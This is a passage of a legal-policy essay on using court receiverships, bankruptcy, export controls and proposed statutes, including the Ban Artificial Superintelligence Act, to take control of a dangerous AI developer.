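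### Bankruptcy as a way out

The old managers could try to escape the receiver by putting the company into Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the usual procedure for reorganizing a business, because managers normally stay in charge there. A receiver generally has to return the property when a bankruptcy case begins, but the bankruptcy judge can let the receiver keep it if that would be better for creditors. The judge can also replace dishonest managers with a trustee, so Halden's directors might not keep control for long.

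Creditors can force a company into bankruptcy too. It usually takes three creditors with undisputed, unsecured claims totaling about $21,000. An AI developer spends so much that it will have many creditors who qualify.

The Second Circuit let a receivership order forbid bankruptcy petitions in *Byers*, but the Fourth Circuit held in *Gilchrist v. General Electric Capital Corp.* (2001) that the receivership court couldn't block a bankruptcy case. A lender had obtained a receiver over Spartan International, a textile maker, and other creditors then filed a bankruptcy petition. The SEC could reply that a private lender had asked for that receiver, whereas an agency can rely on the law-enforcement exception from *First Financial*. Managers who want to resist a receivership still have a reason to file for bankruptcy before a receiver is appointed.

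Bankruptcy wouldn't make the models any safer, since a trustee also works mainly for creditors. Spencer Fane explains that a bankruptcy court can appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to report on a proposed sale of personal data, although the ombudsman can't veto it. Bankruptcy law also provides for a patient care ombudsman when a health care business fails. But it doesn't assign anyone to report on whether selling an AI model would be dangerous.

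### Rivals and faster ways to intervene

A receiver controls only one company, whose competitors can hire its researchers and win its customers. A receiver can reduce a danger specific to that company, such as poor security or a model that nobody else can match. But if other developers are close behind with similar models, stopping the company delays the danger only briefly.

The executive branch can intervene much faster than a court. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). They returned on July 1. The government believed that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it didn't have to prove fraud or show a judge that milder remedies would fail. The action left Anthropic's managers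 in charge of everything else. According to the Cairo Review, the government will probably keep extending its authority over releases this way and consider nationalization only in a crisis, because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a different route to control, a bill that would make AI companies surrender stock until the public owned 50%, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026). For a single dangerous release, an export order is clearly the better tool. A receiver is more useful if the managers are the problem, because a receiver can also take control of training, security and internal use. Receivership would also give the company a hearing before a judge, which it may not get before an export order.

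### What a statute would have to add

Congress could create a receivership for AI developers with public safety as its main purpose. It could borrow much of the design from existing law:

| What to settle | Possible rule | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A specific danger that the developer can't or won't correct | Illinois nursing-home law |
| Choice of receiver | An agency nominates someone from a list of qualified people | SIPA, for failed brokerages |
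| Main duty | Safety first, then the value of the estate | *Plata* |
| Models | The receiver can pause training, withhold a release or refuse a sale, and can delete weights if the judge agrees | None |
| Cloud providers | They must freeze or hand over copies on request | The duties of banks in the Par Funding order |
| Funding | Developers pay into a common fund | SIPA |
| Bankruptcy | Nobody can file without the agency's consent | Banks, which can't use ordinary bankruptcy at all |
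| Ending | The developer can regularly ask the judge to return control | Prison Litigation Reform Act |

The main duty is the most important of these, because without it a receiver with all the other powers would still have to finish Halden's training run. Funding comes next, since a receiver who couldn't pay for salaries and security would be under pressure to sell the models quickly.

Investors would probably demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected such a claim over a savings institution that regulators had seized. It reasoned that the owners had chosen a heavily regulated business and knew the government could take it over. Today's AI investors had no such warning, but future investors would if a law required developers to obtain a license and made receivership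 one of the license's conditions.

Lawmakers have had proposals for AI licensing since at least 2024. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill from that year that thezvi discusses in *RTFB*, included permits, a new federal agency and emergency powers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the broadest current proposal in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human abilities in most areas or could disempower humanity. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter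 from the department. The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The bill does not appear to provide for a receiver. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), mentions none. Under the bill, the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and violators would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. But a dissolved company still has employees, debts and model weights, and someone has to look after them until the agency arrives.

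The ban could also make that job legally risky. Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A receiver who took custody of such a model would possess it, and paying for the servers that store it might count as funding it. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations, so a cautious professional would not accept the appointment unless Congress exempted court-appointed custodians.

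The proposed charter would be a natural place to add a receivership. Lawmakers could let the new department appoint a receiver for a developer it charters, as the Comptroller of the Currency can for a failing national bank. If they wanted a judge to decide, as in an SEC case, they could instead let the department ask a court to appoint the receiver when a developer violated its charter.
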